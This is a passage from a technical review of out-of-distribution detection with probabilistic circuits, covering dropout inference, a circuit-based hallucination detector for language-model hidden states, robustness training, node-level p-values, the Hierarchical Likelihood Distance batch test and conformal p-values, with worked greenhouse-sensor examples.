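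*One-class support vector machines* look for a simple region that contains most in-distribution inputs, without estimating the whole support. In *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution* (Schölkopf, Platt and colleagues, 2001), the user first chooses ν, the highest acceptable probability that a new in-distribution input falls outside the region. The algorithm then learns a function that is positive inside the region and negative outside, built from a weighted sum of similarities to some of the training samples. The user can aim for a false-alarm rate of 1% by setting ν to 0.01, whereas a tree's rate follows indirectly from its leaf size. The region can also leave out a few extreme training samples, so one faulty reading doesn't have to extend it.

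Nearest-neighbor distances provide another route to the support. Bahri, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Label Smoothed Embedding Hypothesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, reject an input if its k-th nearest training sample is too far away. They assume a bounded support and a density that changes gradually, and count an input as OOD if its density is zero. For a suitable distance threshold, they prove that with high probability the rule detects every OOD input, while the false-alarm rate is at most proportional to

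(k/n)^(β/(β + d)).

Here β, which is at most 1, measures how smooth the density is. The bound requires that ordinary data rarely have very low density. In the best case, β = 1, halving the bound takes 4 times as many samples with one feature and 2,048 times as many with ten. The theorem also needs a very large k. With ten features, a million samples and 95% confidence, k must be about 480,000, almost half the training set. The theorem doesn't cover the detector that Bahri and colleagues tested, which uses k = 1 on the internal features of a neural network.

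The false-alarm rate of a single box falls much faster, roughly in proportion to d/n. But the nearest-neighbor theorem also guarantees detection for supports of any shape that meets its conditions, while a box accepts every point inside it, even in regions outside the support.

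## How well have circuits detected foreign inputs in experiments?

An engineer can measure a detector's false-alarm rate with ordinary data alone but needs OOD inputs to measure its detection rate. Few researchers have measured detection rates for circuits, and in 2026 Bhumika K and colleagues still described the attention to OOD detection with circuits as "comparatively limited". Some papers report that circuits detect foreign inputs well, while another reports that they fail badly. Much of this apparent contradiction comes from the papers' use of different scores.

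### Early claims

*Probabilistic Deep Learning using Random Sum-Product Networks* (2018) introduced a simple method of picking a random structure for the circuit and then training its parameters end to end, like those of a neural network. As classifiers, these circuits performed about as well as standard neural networks on several tasks. As generative models, they gave "compelling results in anomaly/out-of-domain detection".

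In *Einsum Networks*, Peharz, Lang and colleagues (2020) sped up circuits and reduced their memory use, each by up to two orders of magnitude. They could then train circuits on SVHN's house numbers and CelebA's faces, and they present the results as faithful generative models of images. But a model can generate convincing images and still give foreign ones a high density, as Glow does with house numbers.

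*Anomaly Detection using Generative Models and Sum-Product Networks in Mammography Scans* (2022) trained a random sum-product network to maximize the likelihood of its training samples, then used the likelihood of each test sample directly as the anomaly score. A generative forest built as a mixture of trees can provide the same kind of score. *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* uses such a forest, but to study how robust its predictions are.

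### Class entropy as an alarm

In *Probabilistic Circuits That Know What They Don't Know*, Ventola, Braun and colleagues (2023) challenged the common assumption that circuits avoid the overconfidence of neural networks, and cited the work on Einsum networks as an example of that assumption. They trained a random sum-product network with 1.65 million edges to classify the digits in SVHN, then tested it on CIFAR-100, CINIC and LSUN, three datasets of scenes and objects such as cars and sofas. With a threshold that accepted 95% of the SVHN images, the circuit flagged only 24% of the LSUN images as foreign.

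The score in this experiment is not the density. It is the entropy of the predicted class,

H(x) = −Σ p(y | x) log p(y | x),

where the sum runs over the ten digits. The circuit has one root per digit, which computes p(x | y), and Bayes' rule converts these densities into class probabilities. The detector rejects an image if the entropy is high, meaning that the circuit can't decide between the digits.

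An input far from every class can still have very low entropy, because its tiny total density cancels in the ratio, as it did in the earlier example with two Gaussian classes.

The experiment therefore shows that a circuit's *classifications* can be overconfident on foreign images, but not that a density threshold would have failed. The circuit already computes p(x) as the denominator in Bayes' rule, so testing a threshold would have taken almost no extra computation. It might have worked, because flows trained on SVHN give photographs lower densities. However, Ventola and colleagues set up their circuit as a classifier, so its p(x) may fit the images poorly.

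### Tractable dropout inference

Ventola and colleagues attribute the failure to the circuits not accounting for *model uncertainty*. Training only estimates a circuit's parameters, and the output for an unfamiliar input may depend heavily on errors in those estimates. *Monte Carlo dropout* is often used to measure this uncertainty in neural networks. It repeats the computation many times, switching off random connections each time, and takes the variance of the outputs as the uncertainty.

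In a circuit, the natural connections to switch off are those below the sum nodes. A sum node then computes

S = δ₁w₁N₁ + δ₂w₂N₂ + … + δₖwₖNₖ,

where each δᵢ is independently 1 with probability q and 0 with probability 1 − q. Sampling this 100 times takes 100 passes. *Tractable dropout inference* instead calculates the mean and variance of every node from those of its children, in a single pass. It starts from the leaves, which have no dropout, so each has its density as its mean and a variance of zero.

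The means are straightforward. Each δᵢ is independent of the child it multiplies, and the children of a product node are independent of each other because they share no variables:

E[S] = q Σ wᵢ E[Nᵢ]

E[P] = E[N₁] × E[N₂] × … × E[Nₖ]

For the variance of a sum node, consider one child N and its switch δ. Since δ is 0 or 1, δ² = δ, so the mean of (δN)² is q E[N²], or q(Var[N] + E[N]²). Subtracting the squared mean, q² E[N]², gives

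Var[δN] = q (Var[N] + (1 − q) E[N]²).

Adding up the children, with their weights and covariances, gives the variance of the sum node:

Var[S] = q Σ wᵢ² (Var[Nᵢ] + (1 − q) E[Nᵢ]²) + q² Σ wᵢwⱼ Cov[Nᵢ, Nⱼ],

where the second sum runs over all pairs with i ≠ j. For a product node, the mean of the square is the product of the children's mean squares, so

Var[P] = Π (Var[Nᵢ] + E[Nᵢ]²) − Π E[Nᵢ]².

In the first greenhouse circuit, which covers only the heater and the vent, the reading "heater off, vent shut" gives the two products values of 0.1 and 0. With q = 0.9, the root has a mean of 0.9 × 0.06 = 0.054 and a variance of 0.9 × 0.6² × 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.000324. The standard deviation is 0.018, one third of the mean. For "heater off, vent open", the density is nine times as high, but the standard deviation is still one third of the mean.

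This happens because the circuit is deterministic. Only one branch below the root is active, so dropout either keeps or removes the whole density. The standard deviation divided by the mean is then √((1 − q)/q) for every possible reading. The same is true of a joint probability tree with a single sum node. Outside its support, both the mean and the variance are zero, which taken literally would mean there is no uncertainty about an impossible input. Dropout inference on such a tree therefore provides no new information about a complete input.

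The ratio of the standard deviation to the mean can distinguish inputs only when several branches are active. If ten branches contribute equally to the density, the standard deviation falls to about a tenth of the mean. A single sum node therefore has high relative uncertainty when its density depends on only a few branches. This can happen far from the training data, but also in the middle of an isolated cluster. Product nodes compound the uncertainty. A product of ten nodes, each with a standard deviation one third of its mean, has a standard deviation 1.37 times its mean.

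### Branches that share a node

The covariances cause the main difficulty. Two product nodes may share a descendant, and switching off a connection below it changes both. Suppose P₁ = T × U and P₂ = T × V, where T, U and V vary independently, each with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1/9. Then

Cov[P₁, P₂] = E[T²] E[U] E[V] − E[T]² E[U] E[V] = Var[T] = 0.11.

With q = 0.9, a sum node that gives P₁ and P₂ equal weights has a variance of 0.196. Leaving out the covariance would give 0.151. In larger circuits with many shared nodes, the covariance of two products has no simple general formula. Ventola and colleagues describe three ways to handle this covariance.

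- **Use the structure.** In a tree-shaped circuit, no two product nodes share a descendant, so their covariance is zero. The most common learning algorithms for sum-product networks produce trees. In a random sum-product network with two-way splits, every product multiplies a node L from one half of the variables by a node R from the other half. The covariance of two such products, L × R and L′ × R′, is Cov[L, L′] E[R] E[R′] + Cov[R, R′] E[L] E[L′] + Cov[L, L′] Cov[R, R′]. Each of these covariances reduces in turn to those of nodes further down.
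- **Use bounds.** By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a covariance is at most √(Var[P₁] Var[P₂]) in absolute value. In the example, this puts the variance of the sum node between 0.056 and 0.246.
- **Copy the shared nodes.** If every shared node becomes several separate nodes with independent dropout, the circuit is a tree. In practice this means setting the covariances to zero, which gives 0.151 in the example. The cost at a sum node then grows linearly with its number of children instead of quadratically, but the result no longer matches what sampling the original circuit would give.

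Classification needs another step, because a class probability is a ratio A/B. Here A is the root for one class times that class's prior probability, and B is the total over all classes. Ventola and colleagues use the approximation

E[A/B] ≈ E[A]/E[B] − Cov[A, B]/E[B]² + Var[B] E[A]/E[B]³.

The mean and variance at the root can therefore be exact while the class probabilities are approximate. The formula also requires E[B] to be positive. This always holds with the Gaussian leaves used in the experiment, but would fail with bounded leaves for any image outside the support of every class.

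### What the improvement amounts to

Ventola and colleagues compare their method with sampled dropout and with two neural networks, a multilayer perceptron and the early image classifier LeNet. They train all the models on SVHN and use 100 random passes for the sampled versions.

| Detector | CIFAR-100 | CINIC | LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 29.3 | 29.9 | 30.3 |
| Circuit, dropout inference | 64.6 | 66.1 | 81.8 |
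| Circuit, sampled dropout | 68.5 | 70.0 | 84.9 |
| Perceptron | 56.0 | 58.1 | 55.9 |
| Perceptron, sampled dropout | 80.8 | 95.9 | 80.5 |
| LeNet | 17.1 | 15.6 | 2.6 |
| LeNet, sampled dropout | 43.4 | 92.9 | 29.5 |

Each of these numbers is the area under a curve that plots the percentage of OOD images flagged against the entropy threshold. Unlike AUROC, this area doesn't take false alarms into account, so a detector that rejected every image would score 100. Adding the same amount to every entropy would also raise the area without changing which images look most unusual.

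The error rates at particular thresholds are more informative. The plain circuit separates SVHN from LSUN best at a threshold of 0.05, with a false-alarm rate of 28.7% and a detection rate of 78.2%. With dropout inference and a threshold of 0.6, the false-alarm rate falls to 13.2% and the detection rate rises to 89.8%. If we join each of these points to the corners of the ROC plot, the areas under the resulting lines are about 0.75 and 0.88. This is an improvement, but a much smaller one than the rise from 30.3 to 81.8.

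A false-alarm rate of 13.2% would still be hard to tolerate. An engineer without OOD images also couldn't have known that 0.05 was the best threshold for the plain circuit.

Dropout inference comes within 3 to 4 points of sampled dropout on the same circuit, with a fraction of the computation. The perceptron with sampled dropout scores much higher than the circuit on CIFAR-100 and CINIC, and about the same on LSUN, so the circuit's advantage here is speed. Dropout inference still requires choosing a dropout probability, which was 0.1 for SVHN and 0.2 for handwritten digits.

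Ventola and colleagues also tested more gradual changes. When they rotated MNIST digits in steps of 5° up to 90°, entropy rose at smaller angles with dropout inference than with the plain circuit, and dropout inference didn't lower accuracy. They then applied 15 kinds of corruption to SVHN, such as frost and Gaussian noise, at five levels of severity. Entropy generally rose with severity, except for zoom blur, pixelation and JPEG compression, which also hardly affected the circuit's accuracy. Most images with these three corruptions weren't OOD by Seleznova and colleagues' definition, which counts an input as in-distribution if the model can classify it correctly.

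### Circuits on a language model's hidden states

Flows detect foreign images much better from a neural network's features than from pixels. *Hallucination as an Anomaly* also applies a circuit to features, but to detect false answers from a language model. Factual answers count as "in-distribution" and hallucinated ones as "OOD".

The detector, PCNET, takes the language model's last hidden state, which can have 4,096 numbers. A small neural network compresses it to 128, and a circuit computes a log-density for the result. Computing this score takes less than 2% of the work of one layer of the language model.

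Unlike the detectors discussed so far, PCNET trains on labeled examples of what it should reject. The default training set has 250 factual and 250 hallucinated states. Four fifths of the training objective rewards high density for factual states. The other fifth penalizes any pair in which the factual state's log-density isn't at least 5 nats above the hallucinated one's, a factor of about 148 in density. The threshold also depends on labels, because it is the one with the best F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) on validation data.

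Across four language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the mean AUROC on three question-answering benchmarks was 0.95 to 0.98 for CoQA, 0.97 to 0.98 for SQuAD and 0.91 to 0.98 for TriviaQA. It was only 0.66 to 0.81 on TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions. The headline figure of 99% matches the result of a side experiment that varied the amount of training data, where the smallest model reached 0.99 on CoQA with 100 examples.

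These results are strong for a supervised detector, but they give little evidence of how well it would detect errors nobody anticipated. The four competing methods include token probabilities and probes that predict how much the meaning of a model's answers varies. None is an ordinary classifier trained on the same 500 labels and features, so we can't tell how much the circuit contributes beyond the labels.

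The score is also not quite an exact likelihood. Each leaf mixes a Gaussian, a Laplace and a Student's t distribution, then raises the result to a learned power between 0 and 1. A density raised to such a power generally no longer integrates to 1, and with heavy tails the integral can be infinite. The paper calls the root's output unnormalized. A constant factor wouldn't change the ranking of hidden states, so this matters little for AUROC. Training also adjusts the compression, so it can raise the density of factual states by squeezing them closer together.

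PCNET also acts as a gate that triggers corrections to the language model's output. With the smallest model, it intervened on 77.9% of prompts in tests where half the answers were factual. It must therefore have intervened on at least 56% of the factual answers, even if it caught every hallucination. The paper also describes this rate as a share of decoding steps, in which case the calculation wouldn't apply. The gate could intervene this often despite a high AUROC because it checks every new token, which gives it many chances to raise a false alarm, and because it starts to intervene 2.9 nats below the anomaly threshold.

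### When robustness weakens the alarm

In *PeTeR*, Ciotinga, Dai and Choi (2026) want a circuit to keep giving high likelihoods to data that noise or an adversary has slightly altered, which is almost the opposite of detecting foreign inputs. Their method adjusts a trained circuit without using any data.

The method makes two copies of the circuit. One becomes the new model P, and the other becomes an adversary Q. The method draws samples from Q and adjusts P to make them more likely, then adjusts Q to favor inputs to which P assigns low probability, and repeats. A penalty keeps Q within a distance ε of the original circuit. This distance is an upper bound on the *Wasserstein distance*, which is the smallest average distance that samples from one distribution must move to turn it into the other.

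The experiments use seven datasets of yes-or-no variables. Ciotinga and colleagues flip one, three or five values in each test record, either at random or in the way that most reduces the record's likelihood under the original circuit. They report only average log-likelihoods, without a detector or threshold, but these averages suggest how a detector would perform. The table gives the drop in average log-likelihood, in nats, after five flips.

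| Dataset | Adversarial flips, original circuit | Adversarial flips, PeTeR | Random flips, original circuit | Random flips, PeTeR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLTCS | 16.9 | 1.9 | 7.2 | 0.9 |
| Plants | 37.9 | 16.1 | 17.9 | 10.3 |
| DNA | 37.9 | 11.9 | 17.0 | 7.0 |
| BBC | 40.0 | 24.0 | 14.1 | 13.6 |

A density threshold detects corrupted records by this drop in log-likelihood. PeTeR shrinks the drop to almost nothing on NLTCS but barely changes it for random flips on BBC. How many corrupted records a detector would miss also depends on how much the log-likelihood varies between records, which the averages don't show. A smaller drop means fewer false alarms if the flips represent harmless noise, but fewer detections if they represent faults.

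The same training objective would tend to remove the zeros from a bounded-support circuit. If Q gives any probability to a region where P is zero, the average log-likelihood is minus infinity, so P has to become positive there if its leaves allow it. Limiting the distance doesn't prevent this, because moving one millionth of the greenhouse's probability by 40 °C changes the average reading by only 0.00004 °C. Even with a very small ε, Q can therefore include readings from a fire.

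### The missing comparison

None of these experiments tests bounded support over continuous variables.

| Work | Leaves | Counted as OOD | Score | Data that set the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ventola and colleagues | Gaussian | Images from other datasets | Class entropy | None; results cover a range of thresholds |
| *Hallucination as an Anomaly* | Mixed Gaussian, Laplace and Student's t | Hallucinated answers | Log-density | Labeled factual and hallucinated states |
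| Ciotinga and colleagues | Over yes-or-no variables | No detection test; records with flipped values | Log-likelihood | No threshold |

A yes-or-no variable always has bounded support, but the zero rule works only if some combinations of values have probability zero. Ciotinga and colleagues report finite averages throughout, so their circuits apparently gave every altered record a positive probability. Bhumika K and colleagues, who use dropout inference as a baseline for their batch test, also restrict their method to discrete variables. These results therefore can't show whether a joint probability tree would detect more faults than a flow or a Gaussian mixture on the same sensor data.

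A fair comparison would use the same false-alarm rate for every model. Suppose a tree gives zero density to 2% of held-out readings. The engineer would set separate density thresholds for the flow and the mixture so that 2% of the same readings fall below each one, then compare how many OOD readings each model rejects. To get a full ROC curve for the tree, they could score each input by the smallest padding that would bring it inside some leaf. Every input already inside a leaf would score zero, so this score can't rank inputs within the support.

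The comparison should also include an *isolation forest*, a common anomaly detector for tabular data. It splits the data at random until each point is alone, and counts a point as unusual if this takes few splits. Every split lies between the smallest and largest training values. If the hottest training reading is 27 °C, a 61 °C reading from a fire falls on the same side of every temperature split, so it gets the same score as the 27 °C reading when the other sensors are unchanged. Any threshold that accepts the 27 °C reading therefore also accepts the 61 °C reading, while a joint probability tree gives 61 °C a density of zero.

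The rival methods could do better on other faults. The zero rule accepts any unusual combination of readings inside one of the tree's boxes, while a Gaussian mixture with full covariance matrices can give the same combination a very low density. The benchmark should therefore report detection rates separately for readings beyond the training range and for unusual combinations within it, because an average over both would depend mostly on how many of each the researchers included.

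## Can a circuit state its own false-alarm rate?

To compare detectors fairly, an engineer has to set each threshold on held-out ordinary data, because a density alone doesn't show how often ordinary inputs score that low. A circuit might make the held-out data unnecessary. It represents a complete distribution, so it determines how often its own draws would fall below any threshold. The *p-value* of an input x is this probability:

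π(x) = P(p(X) ≤ p(x)),

where X is a random draw from the model. A small p-value means that the model rarely produces anything as unusual as x. The first greenhouse circuit, which covers only the heater and the vent, has these p-values:

| Heater | Vent | Probability | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | open | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| on | shut | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| off | shut | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| on | open | 0 | 0 |

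A detector that rejects every input with a p-value of at most α rejects at most a fraction α of samples drawn from the model itself. With α = 10%, the greenhouse detector rejects the last two combinations, and its false-alarm rate is 6%. With α = 5%, it rejects only the impossible combination. The zero rule is the same test with α = 0.

These p-values rank inputs in the same order as the density, so they can't correct a density that ranks inputs badly. If a flow gives an image of a house number a higher density than nearly all of its own samples, the p-value is close to 1 and the detector accepts the image. The p-values are also hard to compute exactly, because the set of inputs with lower density than x generally isn't a box.

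### Combining p-values from the leaves to the root

One way around this is to measure how extreme an input is at each node instead of using the joint density. *Membership Circuits* (Wittelsbach, Skryagin and colleagues, ICML 2026 Hypothesis Testing Workshop) presents a model that efficiently computes exact p-values over many variables, with formal guarantees for testing the hypothesis that an input belongs to the distribution. Bhumika K and colleagues describe the method as turning a trained circuit into a test for single inputs by combining the p-values of nodes upwards into one value at the root. Wittelsbach and colleagues also evaluate the test on OOD detection.

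The obvious combination rules give too many false alarms. The following construction, which uses standard statistical rules and doesn't come from their paper, shows how a single upward pass can produce a valid p-value.

At a product node, the obvious rule is to multiply the children's p-values. Suppose two independent features both have a p-value of 0.2. Their product is 0.04, but the product of two independent p-values is that low about 17% of the time. *Fisher's method* corrects for this. For two p-values u and v, it returns

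uv(1 − ln(uv)),

which is 0.17 here. The children of a product node share no variables, so their p-values are independent under the node's distribution, as the method requires.

If a sum node takes the largest of its clusters' p-values, rejecting values of at most 5% rejects no more than 5% of ordinary readings. This is because each ordinary reading comes from one of the clusters, and its p-value under that cluster is at most 5% no more than 5% of the time. Taking the weighted average, the more obvious rule, can reject too many. Suppose two equally common clusters, winter and summer, lie far apart. A winter reading has a p-value near zero under the summer cluster, so its average is about half its winter p-value, and the same holds in reverse for summer readings. Rejecting averages of at most 5% would then reject about 10% of ordinary readings.

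If the leaves have valid p-values, applying these two rules at every node gives a valid p-value at the root. The guarantee covers only inputs drawn from the circuit's own distribution. The test can also be too cautious, because an input that looks ordinary under any one of a thousand overlapping components gets a high p-value.

The root value usually differs from the p-value of the joint density. In the earlier example of the point (2, 0) under two independent standard Gaussians, the features have p-values of 0.046 and 1, and the joint density has a p-value of 0.135. If the leaves are exponential distributions and the features have the same two p-values, the joint density has a p-value of 0.186. Fisher's method returns 0.186 in both cases. Any rule that uses only the children's p-values must return the same answer for both, so no such rule can always match the joint density's p-value. Fisher's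 result is still a valid p-value for the Gaussians, but it measures extremeness differently than the joint density does.

A detector can't use the joint cumulative function as a p-value, even though the circuits of Broadrick and colleagues compute it exactly. This function gives the probability that a draw is at or below x in *every* variable. With two independent continuous features, it is at most 5% for about 20% of ordinary inputs, and with ten features, for 99.9% of them.

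### The Hierarchical Likelihood Distance

Bhumika K and colleagues also use the outputs of nodes throughout the circuit, but they keep them separate and test batches instead of single inputs. For each input, they collect the probabilities that a chosen set of m nodes gives to the variables in their scopes:

L(x) = (p₁(x), p₂(x), …, pₘ(x)).

They call this the *Hierarchical Likelihood Vector*. If μ_P is its average under the model P and μ_Q its average under the distribution Q of the incoming data, the *Hierarchical Likelihood Distance* (HLD) is the ordinary straight-line distance between them:

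d(P, Q) = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖.

The detector estimates μ_Q by averaging the vectors of the inputs in a batch. The table shows this calculation for the greenhouse with the jammed vent, using the circuit's four leaves and its root.

| Node | Average, healthy | Average, jammed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heater leaf, first product | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Vent leaf, first product | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| Heater leaf, second product | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
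| Vent leaf, second product | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Root | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.26 |

The distance is √(0.43² + 0.54² + 0.26²), or about 0.74. The individual differences also point to the cause, since both vent leaves have changed and neither heater leaf has. In a test on handwritten digits, the circuit had learned zeros and the batch contained eights. The nodes with the largest differences covered the center of the image, where only the eight has a stroke. Bhumika K and colleagues treat these differences as clues to where the shift is, not as causal explanations.

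Even a batch of healthy readings has an average slightly different from μ_P, so the detector needs a threshold. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the vector for one draw from the model, and let tr(Σ) be its *trace*, the sum of the variances of the entries. For a batch of T independent draws, the squared distance has a mean of tr(Σ)/T and a variance of about 2tr(Σ²)/T². Treating it as Gaussian gives the threshold

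τ = √( tr(Σ)/T + (z/T)√(2tr(Σ²)) ),

where z is 1.645 for a 5% false-alarm rate.

In the greenhouse, tr(Σ) is 0.90 and tr(Σ²) is 0.71, so the threshold for 20 readings is 0.38. When the vent is jammed shut, the vent's leaves contribute a distance of 0.69 on their own, so the test rejects every batch of 20 readings.

For a single reading, the threshold is 1.69. The reading "heater on, vent open" is 1.13 from the average, so the test accepts it, although the circuit gives it a probability of exactly zero. The test would need at least three such readings in a row to reject them. One impossible reading among 1,000 ordinary ones would barely move the average, but the zero rule would catch it immediately.

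The distance is a *pseudo-metric*, meaning it can be zero for two different distributions. Suppose the interlock breaks so that the heater and vent become independent, but the heater is still off 60% of the time and the vent is still open 54% of the time. The averages of all four leaves stay the same, and only the root's average changes, by 0.19. If the engineer had chosen only the leaves, the distance would be zero. With the root included, the threshold falls below 0.19 at about 80 readings. The zero rule needs far fewer readings, because 22% of them now have the heater on and the vent open.

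### How the circuit computes the average and covariance

A statistician would normally estimate μ_P and Σ from held-out data. Bhumika K and colleagues compute them from the circuit instead. For a node n with scope S, the average is

Σ p_S(x) × pₙ(x),

where the sum runs over all values of the variables in S, and p_S is the circuit's marginal distribution over S. This requires multiplying two circuits and then adding up the result.

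Smoothness and decomposability aren't enough for this step. Suppose one product node splits four variables into {1, 2} and {3, 4}, while another splits them into {1, 3} and {2, 4}. Multiplying the two nodes gives four factors with overlapping scopes, which in general can't be summed separately.

*Structured decomposability* prevents this. As Peharz defines it, any two product nodes with the same scope must split that scope in the same way. The product of A × B and A′ × B′ is then AA′ × BB′, where A and A′ cover the same variables and so do B and B′. The algorithm can repeat this step down to the leaves. Multiplying two sum nodes gives one term for every pair of children, with one child from each node.

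The root's average in the greenhouse shows the whole calculation. If P₁ and P₂ are the two products, the square of the root is

0.36 P₁² + 0.48 P₁P₂ + 0.16 P₂².

The sum of P₁² is the product of 1² + 0² = 1 for the heater leaf and 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 for the vent leaf, which is 0.82. The sum of P₁P₂ is zero because the two heater leaves give probability to different states, and the sum of P₂² is 1. The average is therefore 0.36 × 0.82 + 0.16 = 0.4552, which rounds to the 0.46 in the table.

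Computing the covariance between two entries requires multiplying three circuits, the marginal and the two chosen nodes. This works because structured decomposability also ensures that any two scopes are disjoint, equal or nested, so the three circuits always split their shared variables in compatible ways.

For a circuit with N nodes, computing each average takes time at most proportional to N², and computing each covariance takes time at most proportional to N³. This is a lot of computation when many nodes are selected, but it is done only once, after training. A joint probability tree meets the structural condition because every product node splits the variables into single ones. The method covers only discrete variables, so a continuous variable such as temperature would still have to be divided into ranges.

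That restriction is there because the statistical analysis uses entries between 0 and 1. Bhumika K and colleagues call this property "boundedness", but it is unrelated to bounded support. A yes-or-no leaf that gives both values positive probability has the property without producing any zeros. A truncated Gaussian has bounded support but may lack the property, because a density can exceed 1. Densities would also make the distance depend on the units, so converting one sensor from Celsius to Fahrenheit would change how much its leaves count.

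### Results on tables and digits

Bhumika K and colleagues tested the method on five tabular datasets: two of census records, and one each of forest plots, Connect-4 positions and electric motor measurements. They divided continuous columns into ranges, then trained each circuit on one class, such as a healthy motor, and used other classes, such as a faulty motor, as OOD data.

The rival methods include the average log-likelihood at the root and *maximum mean discrepancy*, a kernel test that compares two samples by the similarities between their members. Both need a reference sample, which the researchers drew from the circuit. The table gives the percentage of batches that each test rejected at a nominal 5% level. Rejections of held-out ordinary data are false alarms.

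| Batch size | Detected, HLD | Detected, kernel | Detected, root | False alarms, HLD | False alarms, kernel | False alarms, root |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 9.0 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 71.6 | 68.1 | 27.6 | 6.5 | 7.1 | 5.4 |
| 100 | 98.7 | 97.9 | 54.2 | 8.6 | 16.6 | 7.0 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 77.4 | 17.8 | 80.7 | 44.6 |

On single inputs, HLD rejects OOD data about as often as ordinary data. This data is hard for any single-input test, because one census record rarely shows whether it comes from the higher-income group. With ten inputs, HLD detects far more than the root likelihood and slightly more than the kernel test. The typicality test and dropout inference, which also reduce each input to one number, detect 35.2% and 27.5% with ten inputs.

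The average hides large differences between datasets. At batch size 10, HLD detects 97.8% of batches from faulty motors but only 11.7% of those from the wrong kind of Connect-4 game. On Connect-4, the root likelihood detects only 34.2% of OOD batches even at batch size 1,000, while HLD detects all of them.

The detection rates at batch size 10 need some caution because the paper's experiments disagree. In a comparison of node types, leaves and sum nodes together work best, with an average detection rate of 36.9%. The paper uses this combination for its other experiments, yet its main result is 71.6%, about twice as high. On the motor data, the combination detects 12.2% and the leaves alone detect 96.8%. The main experiment gives 97.8% on the same data, close to the rate for leaves alone, so the researchers may have used a different set of nodes in that experiment. For Adult, one of the census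 datasets, two experiments give 10.4% and 96.8%. The advantage over the root likelihood at larger batch sizes looks more reliable than the exact rate at 10.

Adding nodes can make detection worse. On the motor data, sum nodes alone detect essentially nothing, even with 100 readings. Bhumika K and colleagues leave the cause to future work, but scale is a plausible explanation. A node that covers 20 yes-or-no variables, each with a probability of about 0.5, outputs about one in a million. An entry that small can't contribute much to the distance, even if a fault makes it a thousand times smaller. Entries that vary a lot among ordinary inputs but don't change under the fault can also hurt detection by raising the threshold.

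The MNIST experiments with HLD treat one digit as in-distribution and another as OOD. On images shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels, HLD detects 41.9% of single OOD images and 99.7% of OOD batches of ten. At the full 28 × 28 resolution, it detects 64.1% and 99.6%. But with batches of 1,000, HLD also rejects 17.8% of in-distribution batches at 7 × 7 and 82.3% at full resolution.

### Calibrated to the model, not to the data

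To rule out a threshold error as the cause of the 82.3% false-alarm rate in a test designed for 5%, Bhumika K and colleagues also ran the test on batches drawn from the circuit itself. HLD rejects 6.1% of the full-resolution batches of 1,000. On the tables, the rate is between 5.9% and 6.7% for every batch size. These rates are probably slightly above 5% because the squared distance follows a weighted sum of squared Gaussians, which has a longer upper tail than the Gaussian used for the threshold. If one direction accounts for nearly all the variance, the true rate at a nominal 5% is about 6.8%. The engineer can remove this error by computing the exact threshold numerically from the covariance matrix.

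The rest of the false alarms come from the circuit's errors about the data. The test checks whether a batch comes from the *model*, and a large enough batch of ordinary data will fail this test.

Suppose the greenhouse circuit gives the heater-off branch a weight of 60%, but the heater is really off 57% of the time. Even with nothing wrong in the greenhouse, the true average vector is then about 0.055 from the one the circuit computes. This distance stays the same as the number of readings in a batch, T, grows, but the test's threshold shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. For 100 readings, the threshold is 0.17, well above 0.055. Beyond about 950 readings, the threshold is below 0.055 and the test rejects most ordinary batches, and with 10,000 readings the test rejects almost all of them.

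If the engineer trains on 250 independent readings, random variation alone typically causes an error of about three percentage points. Batches therefore need to be much smaller than the training set, even if the circuit has exactly the right structure. The results on the tables loosely fit this pattern. With batches of 1,000, HLD's false-alarm rate is highest on the motor data (35.1%), which has only 2,659 training records, and lowest on the forest data (7.7%), where the circuits train on about 18,000 or 142,000 records.

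More training data won't help much if the circuit can't represent the distribution. At 28 × 28, the circuit generates digits with broken, noisy strokes, so it's not surprising that real digits fail a test of whether they came from the circuit. HLD adds up discrepancies over many nodes, so small errors can accumulate. The researchers also tried larger circuits on the Adult data and found no improvement in detection. But a better fit should mainly reduce false alarms on real data, and they don't report false-alarm rates for that experiment.

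Lowering α doesn't solve the problem either. With batches of 2,500 from the tables, going from 10% to 1% reduces HLD's false-alarm rate only from about 62% to 39%. Smaller batches work better when the shift is large. On the full-resolution digits, batches of ten images have a false-alarm rate of 6.6% and a detection rate of 99.6%, so there is no reason to collect 1,000.

The same mismatch affects single inputs. If beans followed the distribution of the one-leaf joint probability tree that Nyga and colleagues trained on them, the zero rule would never raise a false alarm. But it rejects 95% of ordinary test beans, each of which has a model-based p-value of exactly 0. Held-out p-values can expose this problem, because if a model fits well, no more than about 5% of ordinary inputs should have p-values of 5% or less. Wittelsbach and colleagues report that Membership Circuits can likewise reveal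 when the learned architecture fails to capture the original dataset.

### P-values from held-out data

An engineer can avoid relying on the model's distribution by comparing each new score with the scores of n held-out ordinary inputs. If k of them have a density at or below p(x), the *conformal p-value* of x is

(k + 1)/(n + 1).

For example, if 2 of 99 held-out readings have a density no higher than the new reading's, the new reading's p-value is 3/100. If the new reading comes from the same distribution as the held-out ones, its p-value is at most α with probability at most α, by the same ranking argument as for a tree's margin. This holds for any score and any model, however badly it fits, as long as the engineer doesn't train on the held-out readings.

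Conformal p-values also measure how unusual a density of zero is. Suppose 20 of 999 held-out readings have density zero under a tree. A new reading with density zero then gets a p-value of 21/1,000, or 2.1%, instead of the model's 0. If 95% of the held-out readings have density zero, as with the beans, the p-value is about 95%, and the detector correctly does not treat a zero as evidence of a fault.

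A conformal p-value can't be lower than 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of held-out readings, so a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 needs at least 9,999 readings. The conformal guarantee is an average over possible held-out samples, so the actual rate varies from one sample to another. At α = 5%, its standard deviation around 5% is about 2 percentage points with 99 readings and 0.7 points with 999.

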